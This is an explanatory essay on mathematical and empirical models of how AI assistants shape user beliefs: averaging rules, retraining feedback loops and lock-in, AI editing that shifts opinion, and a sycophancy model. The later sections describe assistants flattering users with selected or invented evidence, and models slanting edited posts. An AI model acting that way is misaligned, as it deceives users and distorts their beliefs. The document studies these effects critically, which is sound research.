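In the earlier example of magnesium and minutes of sleep, Ruth is right to average when she hears the first answer, with a weight of 2/3 on the answer and 1/3 on her own guess. Because the answers share a bias, the total weight she gives them should rise only to 73% after two answers and 78% after ten, and never exceed 80%. If she instead keeps giving each new answer a weight of 2/3, the assistant's share of her estimate reaches 89% after two answers and 96% after three. After ten, almost nothing of her own guess remains.

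*Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) describes both DeGroot's rule and Friedkin and Johnsen's as heuristics with constant weights. A real user might lower β if she notices the assistant repeating itself, or raise it as she comes to trust the assistant more. The one-user formula then no longer holds exactly, but her belief keeps moving towards the assistant's as long as β stays above zero, and levels off short of it only if β falls fast enough.

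### An average cannot leave the range of the opinions in it

A weighted average of two numbers lies between them. Anna starts at 20% and the assistant stays at 80%, so her belief always stays between 20% and 80%. The same is true in the model with a pull toward her starting opinion, because that opinion is already in the range. Pokharel and Dantu state more generally that, under either rule, no group member's opinion goes beyond the most extreme opinions that members held at the start.

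If a user starts at 20%, consults an assistant whose own view stays at 80%, and ends at 95%, averaging cannot by itself explain the change, because an average of their beliefs would lie between 20% and 80%. She may have treated each repetition as fresh evidence. If she gave each answer a likelihood ratio of 4, her belief would rise from 20% to 50%, 80%, 94% and then 98%, passing the assistant's at the third answer. She may also have found evidence elsewhere, or the assistant may have shifted its answers to match what she told it.

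Averaging is a poor rule when agreement is informative, because it leaves a user's belief unchanged when the assistant agrees. If Ruth and her assistant each started at even odds and reached 80% on independent evidence, the combined evidence should take her to 94%, but averaging leaves her at 80%.

Pokharel and Dantu tested whether AI models' beliefs stay within the range. They had three copies of a language model diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms, then revise their answers over five rounds after seeing a neighbour's answers. In some runs, the probability given to the correct disease rose above the highest value any copy had started with, which neither averaging rule allows. The researchers then added a hidden "anchor", a view that keeps pulling each copy regardless of what the others say. This improved the fit for all three models tested, as extra parameters tend to do, but on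 average it clearly improved predictions of runs left out of the fitting for only one, Llama-3.1-70B. The experiment had no human users, but the same two checks would apply to people, namely whether a belief leaves the range and whether a richer model still predicts well on new data.

A belief that levels off inside the range is harder to interpret, because the user could be averaging, or she could be multiplying odds as in Bayes' rule but giving her prior too little weight. The exponents that Kovach and colleagues estimated for people with AI advice also imply an average when written in log odds. In the earlier example of a weekly yes about magnesium, they are equivalent to a reliance weight of 0.22 on an assistant whose view is 72%.

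### Many users of one unmoving source

Researchers who study opinion in networks use the term "stubborn agent" for a member who influences others but never changes her own view. An assistant with a fixed view on coffee is a stubborn agent. Suppose Ruth consults the assistant and Anna only talks to Ruth, with all the weights at 0.1. Anna still ends at the assistant's 80%, because Ruth keeps consulting it and Anna keeps moving towards Ruth. A stubborn agent eventually brings everyone connected to it by a chain of conversations to its view, unless another stubborn agent holds a different one.

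If Anna uses a different assistant that stays at 20%, while Ruth's assistant stays at 80%, the sisters never agree. If each sister gives equal weight to the other and to her own assistant, Ruth settles at 60% and Anna at 40%. So whether people end up agreeing may show only whether they use the same assistant.

In a model from *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents* (Vial and Subramanian, 2022), people come to believe a falsehood even though they keep receiving honest evidence. In every round, each person receives a noisy but honest signal, as if from a news story, and also averages their belief with those of the accounts they follow, a few of which are bots that promote the falsehood. Each belief is a tally of reports for and against a claim, and people average these tallies. In large random networks, people learn the truth at first but later "forget" it and adopt the bots'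 view. The number of rounds before this switch scales as one divided by the bots' share of the accounts people follow. If that share is one in a thousand, the switch comes after something like a thousand rounds.

People in this model forget the truth because the honest reports supporting it level off in their tallies, while the bots add a false report every round. Each person takes over part of her neighbours' tallies, which already include part of their own neighbours' tallies, and so on along chains that eventually reach a bot.

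Vial and Subramanian chose to average tallies mainly because it made the mathematics tractable, and the result is much worse for the user than the one for averaged probabilities. If Anna averages probabilities, and her own nights of sleep are a steady, unbiased source of evidence, her belief ends up between what that evidence supports and what the assistant says, as it did with the pharmacist. She would forget the truth entirely only if she counted the assistant's repeated answer as a new report each time.

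Averaging can also lead a large group to the truth. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson defined a member's influence as the weight of her starting opinion in the group's final consensus. Förster and colleagues report what the two proved: as a society grows, its consensus approaches the truth if even the most influential member's share of influence shrinks towards zero, and fails to do so otherwise. The theorem assumes that people's starting errors are independent and cancel out on average.

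Suppose a thousand people each start with an estimate, and their errors are independent with a variance of 1. If they have equal influence, the consensus has an error variance of 1/1000. If one of them has an influence of 0.3, her error alone contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance, and adding more people doesn't reduce that contribution. A stubborn assistant that everyone listens to, directly or through others, eventually has an influence of 1, so the crowd's error becomes equal to the assistant's.

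This can happen even when the assistant is good. If its error variance is 0.1, a tenth of any one user's, a user who can only choose between its estimate and her own does better to take the assistant's. But that variance is a hundred times what the thousand users could have achieved by pooling what they knew. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar retell the best-known case of such pooling, a 1906 contest at an agricultural fair in Plymouth to guess the weight of a slaughtered ox. The median of the 787 valid entries was within 1% of the true weight, 1,198 pounds. If all the contestants had first asked one adviser and moved their guesses most of the way to the adviser's figure, Francis Galton, who collected the entries, would have learned little more from the median than the adviser's opinion.

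### Experiments that set DeGroot against Bayes

Chandrasekhar and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people in groups actually average their beliefs. They ran the same game with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 university students in Mexico City. In each game, seven players sat apart from one another and guessed which of two bags was in use. One bag held five yellow balls and two blue, and the other held two yellow and five blue. Each player first received one private signal that was right with probability 5/7. In every later round, she saw the previous guesses of the players linked to her in a network and guessed again. A game lasted six rounds on average, and the researchers paid players for a correct guess in a randomly chosen round.

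Because the players could pass on only a guess of yellow or blue, the researchers used a simplified DeGroot rule, in which a player adopts the majority colour among her own and her neighbours' last guesses. The predictions of this rule and Bayes' rule differ most clearly for close-knit groups that the researchers call clans, in which each player has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. Under the majority rule, once all the members of a clan agree, they keep that guess forever, even if it is wrong. The table gives the results for cases where the two theories predict different behaviour.

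| | Majority rule predicts | Bayes predicts | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clan stays with a wrong guess | 100% | 0% | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Player changes her guess after she could have worked out the majority of the original signals | 100% | 0% | 94.5% | 60.0% |

The researchers then estimated which mixture of the two types best fit each group's play as a whole. The estimated share of Bayesians was 10% among the villagers and 50% among the students, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. The villagers' estimate is compatible with no Bayesians, and the students' with anything from about 15% to 85%. The groups differed in education, country and much else, so the comparison doesn't explain why the mixture varies.

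These results are about yellow-or-blue guesses, and the majority rule makes an odd prediction for someone who consults only an assistant. The rule counts two guesses, hers and the assistant's. If they differ, it's a tie and she keeps her own, so she would never change her mind, however often she asked. Similarly, if Ruth, Anna and their mother all talk to one another and all consult the assistant, each has two links inside the family and one outside. If all three ever agreed that coffee is harmless, the assistant's answers would never change their minds. Under the original DeGroot rule, which uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, all three would end at 80%. The prediction therefore depends heavily on whether people respond to "probably, about 80%" or only to "yes".

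An experiment by Corazzini, Pavesi, Petrovich and Stanca (2012) is closer to the original rule. As Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe it, players in networks of four each received a number, could pass on exact numbers, and had to estimate the average of all four starting numbers. In their final estimates, they counted some of the starting numbers more than once, as DeGroot's rule predicts. The evidence from networks of three is less consistent. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi, Gale and Kariv whose data fit Bayesian behaviour, but Förster and colleagues cite later work by the same three researchers as showing that people fail to account for repeated information even in groups that small.

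*An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) tested repetition in another way, with players who guessed one after another and saw some of the earlier guesses. A player who used only her private signal would have been right 69% of the time. In sparse networks, where each player saw few of the earlier guesses, the last eight players in each sequence of forty were right 8.7 percentage points more often than that. In dense networks, the improvement was only 4.1 points, apparently because players treated guesses copied from one another as separate evidence. The experiment did not directly test one behavioural rule against another, so this explanation is less certain than the difference itself. A user who asks five friends about coffee would be in much the same position as a player in a dense network if all five had asked the same assistant.

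The experiments might overstate how much an assistant's users double-count, because an assistant's repetition is easier to notice than a network's. Anna knows that her ten answers came from one place, whereas a player in a network has to work out that her neighbour's guess may echo her own. However, Chandrasekhar and colleagues showed every player a map of the whole network and let her keep a record of her neighbours' past guesses, and most of the villagers still followed the majority. The players also knew that everyone had started with a signal of the same quality, so they had no reason to trust one neighbour more than another. A user has to decide how much better informed the assistant is than she is, and these experiments don't estimate the β she would choose.

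## Theory: an assistant that learns back from its users

In the averaging models so far, users' beliefs don't affect the assistant's view. But companies train new versions on recent web text and user feedback, some of which repeats what people heard from an earlier version. Suppose Ruth posts on a forum that coffee delays sleep, partly because her assistant agreed, and the next version learns from her post. When she asks again, the answer partly reflects her own opinion. This loop runs from one version to the next, unlike an assistant agreeing with something she said earlier in the same conversation.

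Suppose Ruth starts at even odds and her own nights of sleep give her evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, which takes her to 67%. The new version has learnt about coffee only from her, so it also puts the probability at 67%. If she treats its answer as independent evidence and combines it with her own, she reaches 80%. The next version learns 80% from her, and she combines this with her own evidence to get 89%. Another round takes her to 94%, although her evidence still supports only 67%.

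A user who averages opinions would stay at 67%, because the assistant only agrees with her. The loop matters for her only when other people are in it, because it can then change how much each person's opinion counts.

### Retraining in a group of averaging users

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add such an assistant to the DeGroot model. Each person receives one noisy but unbiased signal about some quantity at the start. After that, people only average the beliefs of their contacts with the assistant's view, while the assistant averages its own previous view with theirs:

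assistant's new view = ρ × its old view + (1 − ρ) × training average

user's new belief = (1 − β) × average of her contacts' beliefs + β × assistant's view

The training average is a weighted average of everyone's current beliefs. The weights α represent how much of the training data comes from each person or group. The reliance weight β can differ between users. The parameter ρ is the share of its old view that the assistant keeps at each update, so a low ρ means fast retraining. The assistant has no information of its own, and its first view is the training average of people's starting beliefs.

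Everyone's belief converges to the same number. All the signals are equally good, so the best possible consensus is their simple average. The "learning gap" is the distance between the actual consensus and this average, and the assistant improves learning if it narrows the gap.

To see what affects the gap, the researchers divide people into two "islands", a majority and a minority, who talk mostly among themselves. For example, a town might have 200 people in a large district and 100 in a small one, with any two people ten times as likely to be in contact if they live in the same district. The large district's signals should get two-thirds of the weight in the consensus. Without an assistant they get 78%, because people in the large district have more contacts, so their starting beliefs spread further.

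Now add an assistant whose training data represents the districts in proportion to their size. Putting these numbers into the paper's exact solution gives the large district the following weight in the final consensus:

| Reliance weights | Fast retraining (ρ = 0.1) | Slow retraining (ρ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in both districts | 74% | 67% |
| 0.05 in the large district, 0.5 in the small | 83% | 68% |
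| 0.5 in the large district, 0.05 in the small | 59% | 66% |

With slow retraining, the consensus stays near the ideal 67% in all three cases, because the assistant keeps returning close to its first view, which it formed before people had talked to one another or to it. With fast retraining, the assistant follows current beliefs, and the consensus depends on who uses it. In the second row, people in the small district replace half of their belief each round with an average that comes mostly from the large district, so their own signals lose influence. People in the large district hardly use the assistant and keep passing their own signals around. The consensus then ends up further from the ideal than it would with no assistant.

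### The threshold for fast retraining

A company doesn't know exactly who talks to whom or how much each group relies on its assistant. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that reduce the learning gap for every level of segregation within a given range and every pair of reliance weights between 0 and 1. They prove that a range of training weights does this when ρ is above a certain threshold. When ρ is below the threshold, so that retraining is faster, practically none do (the set of such weights has measure zero).

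Fast retraining can still improve learning under the theorem. In the first row of the table, it improves the consensus from 78% to 74%. But below the threshold, no single choice of training weights is guaranteed to help in every case, because one unfavourable pattern of reliance is enough to break the guarantee. The threshold depends on the relative size of the groups and the assumed range of segregation, and the theorem doesn't give it in weeks or months between versions.

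When both groups rely on the assistant equally, the majority's final weight lies between its weight in the training data and its weight in ordinary conversation. This helps explain why, if the majority's share of the training data is high enough, the assistant makes learning worse at any level of segregation, and why the gap grows as segregation increases. For a majority twice the size of the minority, the cut-off is 80%, which is also the most weight that conversation alone could give it. An assistant with a higher training weight can therefore only add to the imbalance.

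Giving the minority extra weight helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. Suppose the assistant gives the large district only 40% of its training weight, retrains fast, and has a reliance weight of 0.1 in both districts:

- If people are only 1.2 times as likely to be in contact within a district as across districts, the large district's weight falls from 68% to 65%, slightly further from the ideal.
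- If they are ten times as likely, it falls from 78% to 65%, which is much better.
- If they are a hundred times as likely, it falls from 80% to 47%, which is worse than having no assistant.

In the last case, the districts communicate so little directly that the assistant becomes their main link, and its training weights largely determine the consensus. A correction that suits one town could therefore mislead another.

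### One assistant for everything, or one for each subject

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global assistant with several local ones. In this version, each district has first-hand information about only one of two topics. Each local assistant covers one topic and trains only on the beliefs of the district informed about it. That district also relies on the assistant more than the other district does. Local assistants reduce the learning gap on both topics compared with having none. Replacing them with one global assistant makes learning worse on at least one topic.

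The reason is that a global assistant uses the same training weights for both topics. If it gives the large district more weight, which is right for the topic that district knows better, it must give the small district less weight on the topic the small district knows better. In the earlier town with fast retraining, if each district has a reliance weight of 0.2 on its own local assistant and 0.1 on the other, the informed district's weight is 87% on the large district's topic and 53% on the small district's. Without an assistant, the figures are 78% and 22%. Under a global assistant, the two figures must add up to 100%.

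Part of this advantage comes from how the model represents ignorance. People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero instead of no opinion, and their zeros enter the average like any other belief. A global assistant that could tell which users were informed about each topic and give them more weight would avoid much of the problem, but the theorem rules this out by requiring common weights.

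### What a single starting signal leaves out

Each person receives one signal and no later evidence, so the model only describes how a group divides weight among its original opinions. Anna can't discover from a month of sleeping well that the consensus about coffee is wrong, and no new clinical trial enters the training data. Any error in the consensus is permanent, with or without an assistant, so the model can't show whether later evidence would correct it.

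The model also leaves out any benefit of retraining, because the truth in it never changes. In practice, slow retraining would leave users with old information about a subject that changes, such as the side effects of a new drug. The assistant in the model learns only from its users' beliefs, so the model doesn't cover an assistant that has information from medical trials none of its users has seen.

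### Evidence that comes back as independent evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models users who each make a new noisy measurement of the same quantity in every round. Each user combines all her measurements with the assistant's latest estimate by adding precisions, as if the two were independent. The assistant combines the estimates of all its users, so its estimate already contains her earlier measurements, but neither she nor the assistant corrects for this.

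A "trust matrix" lists how much weight each party gives to every other party's stated precision. With one assistant and N − 1 users who don't talk to one another, the matrix needs only two numbers: λ₁, the factor by which each user's stated precision is multiplied in the assistant's training, and λ₂, the factor by which each user multiplies the assistant's. A value of 1 means taking the stated precision at face value, 0.1 means dividing it by ten, and values above 1 mean treating the other party as more reliable than it claims.

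The condition for lock-in follows from tracing one measurement around the loop:

1. A user makes a measurement, and the assistant's training accepts a share λ₁ of its precision.
2. Each of the N − 1 users accepts a share λ₂ of that from the assistant.
3. At the next update, the assistant's training collects it again from all N − 1 users, with a discount of λ₁ each time.

Each trip around the loop therefore multiplies the precision credited to the old measurement by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the copies shrink and new measurements eventually outweigh them. If it is above 1, the copies grow exponentially, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate. Qiu and colleagues prove that users' beliefs converge to the truth when the product is at most 1, and that when it is above 1 they have zero probability of doing so. (The theorem as printed refers to each user's private estimate, which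 would converge anyway, but the proof concerns the belief that includes the assistant's answers.)

For 100 users and trust of 0.1 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. This is exactly on the boundary, so beliefs still reach the truth, although users become overconfident on the way. If trust is 0.11 in both directions, the product is 1.21 and the group locks in. In 15 simulations at each of three values of the product, beliefs moved towards the truth at 0.9 and 1.0, and settled on a false value in every run at 1.1.

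A lone user with trust of 0.11 in both directions has a product of only 0.0121. Even if she and the assistant take each other's precision at face value, the product is exactly 1 and she doesn't lock in. Ruth was in this position in the coffee example, where her confidence kept rising. Lock-in requires at least one side to treat the other as more reliable than it claims. If Ruth counts the assistant's precision at 1.5 times its stated value and the assistant's training counts hers at 80%, the product is 1.2. Qiu and colleagues point out that personalizing an assistant replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but in their model each small one requires much more trust.

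A large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in either, because training may give each user less weight as the group grows. If each of 100 users gets a weight of 0.01, the product equals λ₂, and lock-in would require users to trust the assistant's estimate more than its stated confidence warrants. Lock-in therefore depends on the total weight that training gives to users' beliefs, multiplied by how much each user trusts the assistant's estimate.

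A "false" belief in this theorem can also be close to the truth. Once the product exceeds 1, the final belief depends mostly on early evidence. At a trust of 0.11, it is about as accurate as an estimate based on 21 rounds of measurements from all 100 users, assuming the assistant takes no measurements of its own. At a trust of 0.2, the equivalent falls to about three rounds. The users' stated precision still grows without limit, so even users whose belief is nearly right will eventually stop responding to new evidence.

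### One hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with 100 simulated people, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. Each held a short opinion on a topic from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which saw the group's opinions. They then revised their own opinions. A larger model scored each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

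Opinions became less diverse on all four topics and converged near one of the extremes, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier from the US Supreme Court, opinions were initially split into two camps with an average near 0.5, but after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9. Averaging with equal weights would have kept the group near 0.5, so some other process must have moved it.

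The prompts are one possible cause, since they told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, assigned each a level of trust in it, and instructed them to take an unambiguous stance. The same model also simulated everyone, so its biases could have pushed all 100 in one direction even without a feedback loop. The simulation illustrates how a group might lose its diversity of opinion, but it is weak evidence about how human users would respond.

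### Conversation logs around model updates

The same researchers looked for evidence from human users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT's models through a website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest, and arranged these in a tree with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts in users' messages are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

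Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. They suggest users may have moved some kinds of tasks from one model to the other, but doubt this explains the large difference on moral and political subjects.

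They also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on what people write, such as the seasons or the growth of the user base, change gradually, so a sharp bend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version had an effect. On the main measure, diversity turned downward at all three switches they could study. But for the last switch, a GPT-3.5-turbo update, one alternative measure suggested a rise (p = 0.06) and others showed no clear change.

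The researchers followed the most active 1% of users to check whether individuals changed, and not only the mix of users. They controlled for each user's identity, the date, language and other factors. All six measures of diversity fell after version updates, but only two fell by a statistically significant amount. The p-value for the main measure was 0.07. In a separate analysis, diversity fell with greater use among heavy users but rose with greater use among light users. The rise may have occurred because new users discover more things to do with the assistant, or because those who find it repetitive stop using it.

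Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Even if the updates caused them, feedback from users' beliefs is only one possible explanation. A new version may also write in a different style, refuse different requests or be better at certain tasks, and any of these could change what people ask about. Because the logs contain only messages, they don't measure beliefs directly, and a user who asks about fewer political subjects may be just as unsure about each of them as before. A stronger test would randomly assign users to versions trained with and without recent user data and ask them about their beliefs before and after using them.

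### An AI that rewrites what people say to one another

An assistant can also affect beliefs by editing what people write to each other. LinkedIn, for example, offered for more than two years to improve users' posts before publication. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how such editing affects the opinion a text expresses. They had nine language models edit human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the author's meaning. Five automatic classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit.

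Models from all five developers shifted the opinions expressed in the posts they edited in consistent directions. When Google's Gemma 3 improved social media posts on six topics, for example, it shifted them in favour of five, including feminism and abortion, and against atheism. The opinions the models stated when asked correlated only moderately with these shifts (0.41). The models expressed a positive opinion of atheism, for instance, but tended to make posts about it more negative. Asking an assistant for its view may therefore be a poor way to predict how it will edit.

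Tsirtsis and colleagues put this editing into the Friedkin–Johnsen model, where γ is again the weight of a person's starting opinion. Here people hear an edited version of what others think:

opinion others perceive = m × actual opinion + (1 − m) × AI's neutral point

The neutral point is the opinion that editing leaves unchanged, and m is the share of the original opinion that remains after editing. Unlike the assistants in the two feedback models, this AI never learns from its users. Its effect builds up because people absorb edited opinions and express them in their own posts, which the AI then edits.

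Suppose the average starting opinion is 0.4, the neutral point is 1, m is 0.9 and γ is 0.3. A single edit raises the average to 0.46. If everyone has the same γ and influence between people is balanced, the eventual shift is the effect of one edit multiplied by:

(1 − γ) / (γ + (1 − γ)(1 − m))

The multiplier here is 1.9, so the average eventually rises from 0.40 to 0.51. The multiplier exceeds 1 whenever m(1 − γ) is greater than γ, which for m = 0.9 means γ below about 0.47. People who hold more firmly to their starting opinions still shift, but by less than the effect of a single edit. Gentler editing has a smaller effect each time but a larger multiplier, because more of each earlier distortion survives the next edit.

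The researchers then simulated opinions on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the editing patterns they had measured for Gemma 3. When 60% of simulated users had their posts on abortion edited, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit. The shift was largest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the AI favoured the minority.

They also audited the "Explain this post" feature on X, which uses the assistant Grok to add context to users' posts. They submitted 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them, five times each, and another language model classified the 1,170 resulting claims. Grok's claims supported the anti-abortion posts more often than the posts in favor of abortion rights, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The researchers traced this difference to X's instruction to provide insights "challenging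 mainstream narratives". When they removed it, they no longer found a statistically significant bias.

Neither experiment measured people's beliefs. The editing tests compared texts, and the network simulation assumed how people respond to them. The evidence for bias in the edits is therefore stronger than the evidence for the shift in opinion that the model predicts from it. The posts in the audit also dated from 2016.

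### Does feedback always harm learning?

The three models disagree partly because they compare the assistant with different alternatives. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a group without an assistant already gives too much weight to the majority, so an assistant can improve on it, though fast retraining makes that improvement unreliable. In the lock-in model, each user would eventually learn the truth from their own measurements, so in the long run an assistant can't improve their beliefs but can harm them. It harms the final belief when the product of numbers and trust exceeds 1.

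Below the lock-in threshold, users' beliefs still approach the truth, but at any given moment users are much surer than they should be because they count each measurement several times. For 100 users with trust of 0.09, each trip around the loop returns 81% of the precision from the trip before, so the assistant eventually credits a measurement with about five times as much precision as it did at first. The averaging models can't show this problem because they represent a belief as a single number, with no measure of certainty.

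In the editing model, any consistent slant moves the average opinion, however stubborn people are. The model's threshold determines only whether the network makes the shift larger than a single edit would. The model describes opinions but doesn't specify a true answer, so a shift isn't necessarily an error. If people began with a false belief, the same process could bring them closer to the truth.

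To apply the two feedback thresholds to a real assistant, a researcher would need to know how heavily its training weights users' beliefs, how quickly new versions replace what earlier ones learnt, and how far users discount its answers. Neither paper estimates these quantities for a commercial assistant. Experiments on AI advice can measure how far users discount an answer, but how heavily training weights their beliefs depends on data and methods that companies control.

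## Theory: an assistant that agrees with the user

A feedback loop can also form inside a single conversation, when the assistant's answer depends on what the user has just said. If Ruth writes that coffee must be keeping her awake and asks whether that's right, a sycophantic assistant will tend to agree. It would also tend to agree if she wrote that coffee never bothers her.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that chatbots tend to agree with users because they are trained on human feedback, and users often give agreeable answers better ratings. They built a model to test whether this sycophancy could cause "delusional spiraling", in which people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs over long conversations with a chatbot.

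### One round of the conversation

In the model, a claim is either true or false, and the user starts at even odds. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time and says that they are safe the other 30%.
2. The assistant privately draws two new pieces of evidence. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
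3. The assistant reports one of the two.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule.

In the third step, the assistant uses one of two strategies. The impartial strategy is to pick one of the two pieces of evidence at random and report it truthfully. The sycophantic strategy is to give whichever report, true or false, will most increase the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated. Suppose she has said that vaccines are dangerous, and the day's evidence is a study that found no link with autism and a child's severe reaction to a flu shot. An assistant using the sycophantic strategy would report the child's reaction, or falsely report that the study found a link.

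The sycophancy rate π is the probability that an answer follows the sycophantic strategy. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of 50% to 70% for leading models. Neither strategy is designed to convince the user of anything, so if she becomes sure of a falsehood, it is a by-product of the assistant validating her statements one at a time.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They called it a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point, and counted how often this happened. They chose the settings arbitrarily but found that the general pattern didn't depend strongly on them.

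### Why twelve confirmations are enough

The first user they studied is "naive", meaning she takes the assistant to be impartial. Each report in favour of a claim therefore multiplies her odds by a likelihood ratio of (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5, and each report against it divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of reports for and against matters. If she starts at 50%, a difference of eleven in favour raises her belief to 98.9%, and a difference of twelve raises it to 99.2%. A conversation of 100 rounds is more than long enough for such a difference to arise.

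With an impartial assistant, each answer supports the falsehood with probability 40%, regardless of what the user believes. With a sycophantic one, the probability depends on her belief, because a user who leans towards the falsehood states it more often and so gets more support for it. If her belief in the falsehood is p, the probability that the next answer supports it is πp + 0.4(1 − π):

| Her belief in the falsehood | Impartial assistant | π = 0.5 | π = 0.8 |
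|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 45% | 48% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 56% |
| 77% | 40% | 59% | 70% |
| 92% | 40% | 66% | 82% |

Once the probability passes 50%, her next step is more likely to be towards the falsehood than away from it. At π = 0.8, this tipping point comes when her belief in the falsehood passes 52.5%, so a single unlucky answer is enough to reach it. The tipping point is 60% at π = 0.5 and 90% at π = 0.2. If π is below one in six, there is no tipping point, and on average the evidence always moves her back towards the truth. A user who leans towards the truth early on also becomes sure of it faster, so the simulated users split into one group confident of the truth and another confident of the falsehood.

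At π = 1, the answers contain no information about the world, and half the users become convinced of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues explain that the side a user ends up on depends on the opinion she first expressed. But she picks a new statement in every round, so under the model's rules, a user who begins by stating the falsehood ends up convinced of it only about 74% of the time.

To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of made-up reports, the researchers also simulated a control assistant that, with probability π, gives a random report regardless of what the user says. This assistant also misled naive users, but significantly less often at every value of π above zero. When all its answers are random, the user's belief drifts like a tally of coin tosses and reaches 99% for the falsehood within 100 rounds about 23% of the time. The difference between 23% and 50% arises because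 the sycophantic assistant's answers depend on what the user says.

### Factual assistants and informed users

Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. One was a "factual" assistant, which chooses which of the two pieces of evidence to report but can't invent anything. The other was an "informed" user, who knows both strategies and starts out considering every sycophancy rate π from 0 to 1 equally likely. She revises her beliefs about the claim and π together.

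| User | Assistant | When spirals are significantly more common than with an impartial assistant | Size of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Can invent | At every π from 0.1 up | Reaches 50% at π = 1 |
| Naive | Factual | At every π from 0.1 up | Rises much more slowly |
| Informed | Can invent | At π from 0.1 to 0.5 | Plotted on a scale up to 1.5% |
| Informed | Factual | At every π from 0.2 up | Plotted on a scale up to 1.5% |

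A factual assistant can still mislead a naive user by choosing which evidence to show her. If vaccines are safe but she says they are dangerous, a randomly picked piece of evidence will support her 40% of the time, while at least one of two pieces will support her 64% of the time. If the assistant always shows her a supporting piece when it has one, about 15% of naive users would eventually become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous if the conversation never ended. The 15% is calculated from the model's rules, because the paper shows the rates for this pairing of assistant and user only on a chart.

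An informed user is much better protected because she gives agreement less weight. Suppose she knows that π is 0.8. The assistant agrees with a true statement with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and with a false one with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.05, so she would need 104 agreements in a row to get from 50% to 99%. A contradiction keeps its full ratio of 1.5, because only an impartial answer can contradict her.

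In the simulations, the user has to learn the assistant's sycophancy rate, π, from the conversation, and she usually does. If the assistant can invent evidence and π is high, it agrees with almost everything she says, so she soon becomes suspicious and her belief in the claim stays near 50%. This is why spirals become less common again from π = 0.6. At lower rates, the assistant contradicts her often enough that she believes it is mostly impartial, and she may then put too much trust in a run of agreement. The random control assistant shows the opposite pattern, and at π = 0.8 and above it is more dangerous for her than the sycophantic one because its errors are unrelated to what she has said.

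For informed users, a factual sycophant, which selects flattering truths, does more harm than an assistant that invents agreement. Chandra and colleagues suggest that its sycophancy is harder to detect statistically. If a user who thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false makes ten statements about it, an impartial assistant supports about five of them, one that always invents agreement supports all ten, and one that always selects flattering truths supports seven or eight. An impartial assistant would support all ten in only one of 1,024 such conversations, but seven or more in about 17% of them.

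A second reason is probably that flattering truths still contain information. If the user knew that the assistant always selects them, its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 1.3 in favor of her view, and its failure to agree would have a ratio of 2.25 against it. She can therefore learn from the assistant, but because the evidence is noisy, it will occasionally mislead her. If she knew that an assistant always invents agreement, she would learn nothing from it and stay at 50%, so she would never become sure of a falsehood. Part of the factual assistant's higher risk would therefore also exist with an impartial assistant.

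### Are these users "ideal Bayesians"?

The paper's title applies to both kinds of user, but only one kind has a correct model of a sycophantic assistant. The naive user applies Bayes' rule correctly but gives sycophancy zero probability, so no amount of agreement can make her suspect it. All the large rates of confidence in the falsehood occur with this misspecified model. When the assistant is impartial, her model is correct, and her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is (2/3)^12, or 0.8%, which is below the upper limit of 1 in 99 for users with a correct model.

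The informed user is correctly specified and considers all sycophancy rates equally likely, so the ceiling holds for her risk averaged evenly over π. Her risk at a particular value of π could be somewhat higher. Chandra and colleagues don't compare their results with this ceiling, but the comparison follows from their assumptions. It suggests that sycophancy can increase a correctly specified user's small risk, but that a spiral in half of all conversations requires a user who wrongly takes the assistant to be impartial. This is a narrower claim than the paper's title makes.

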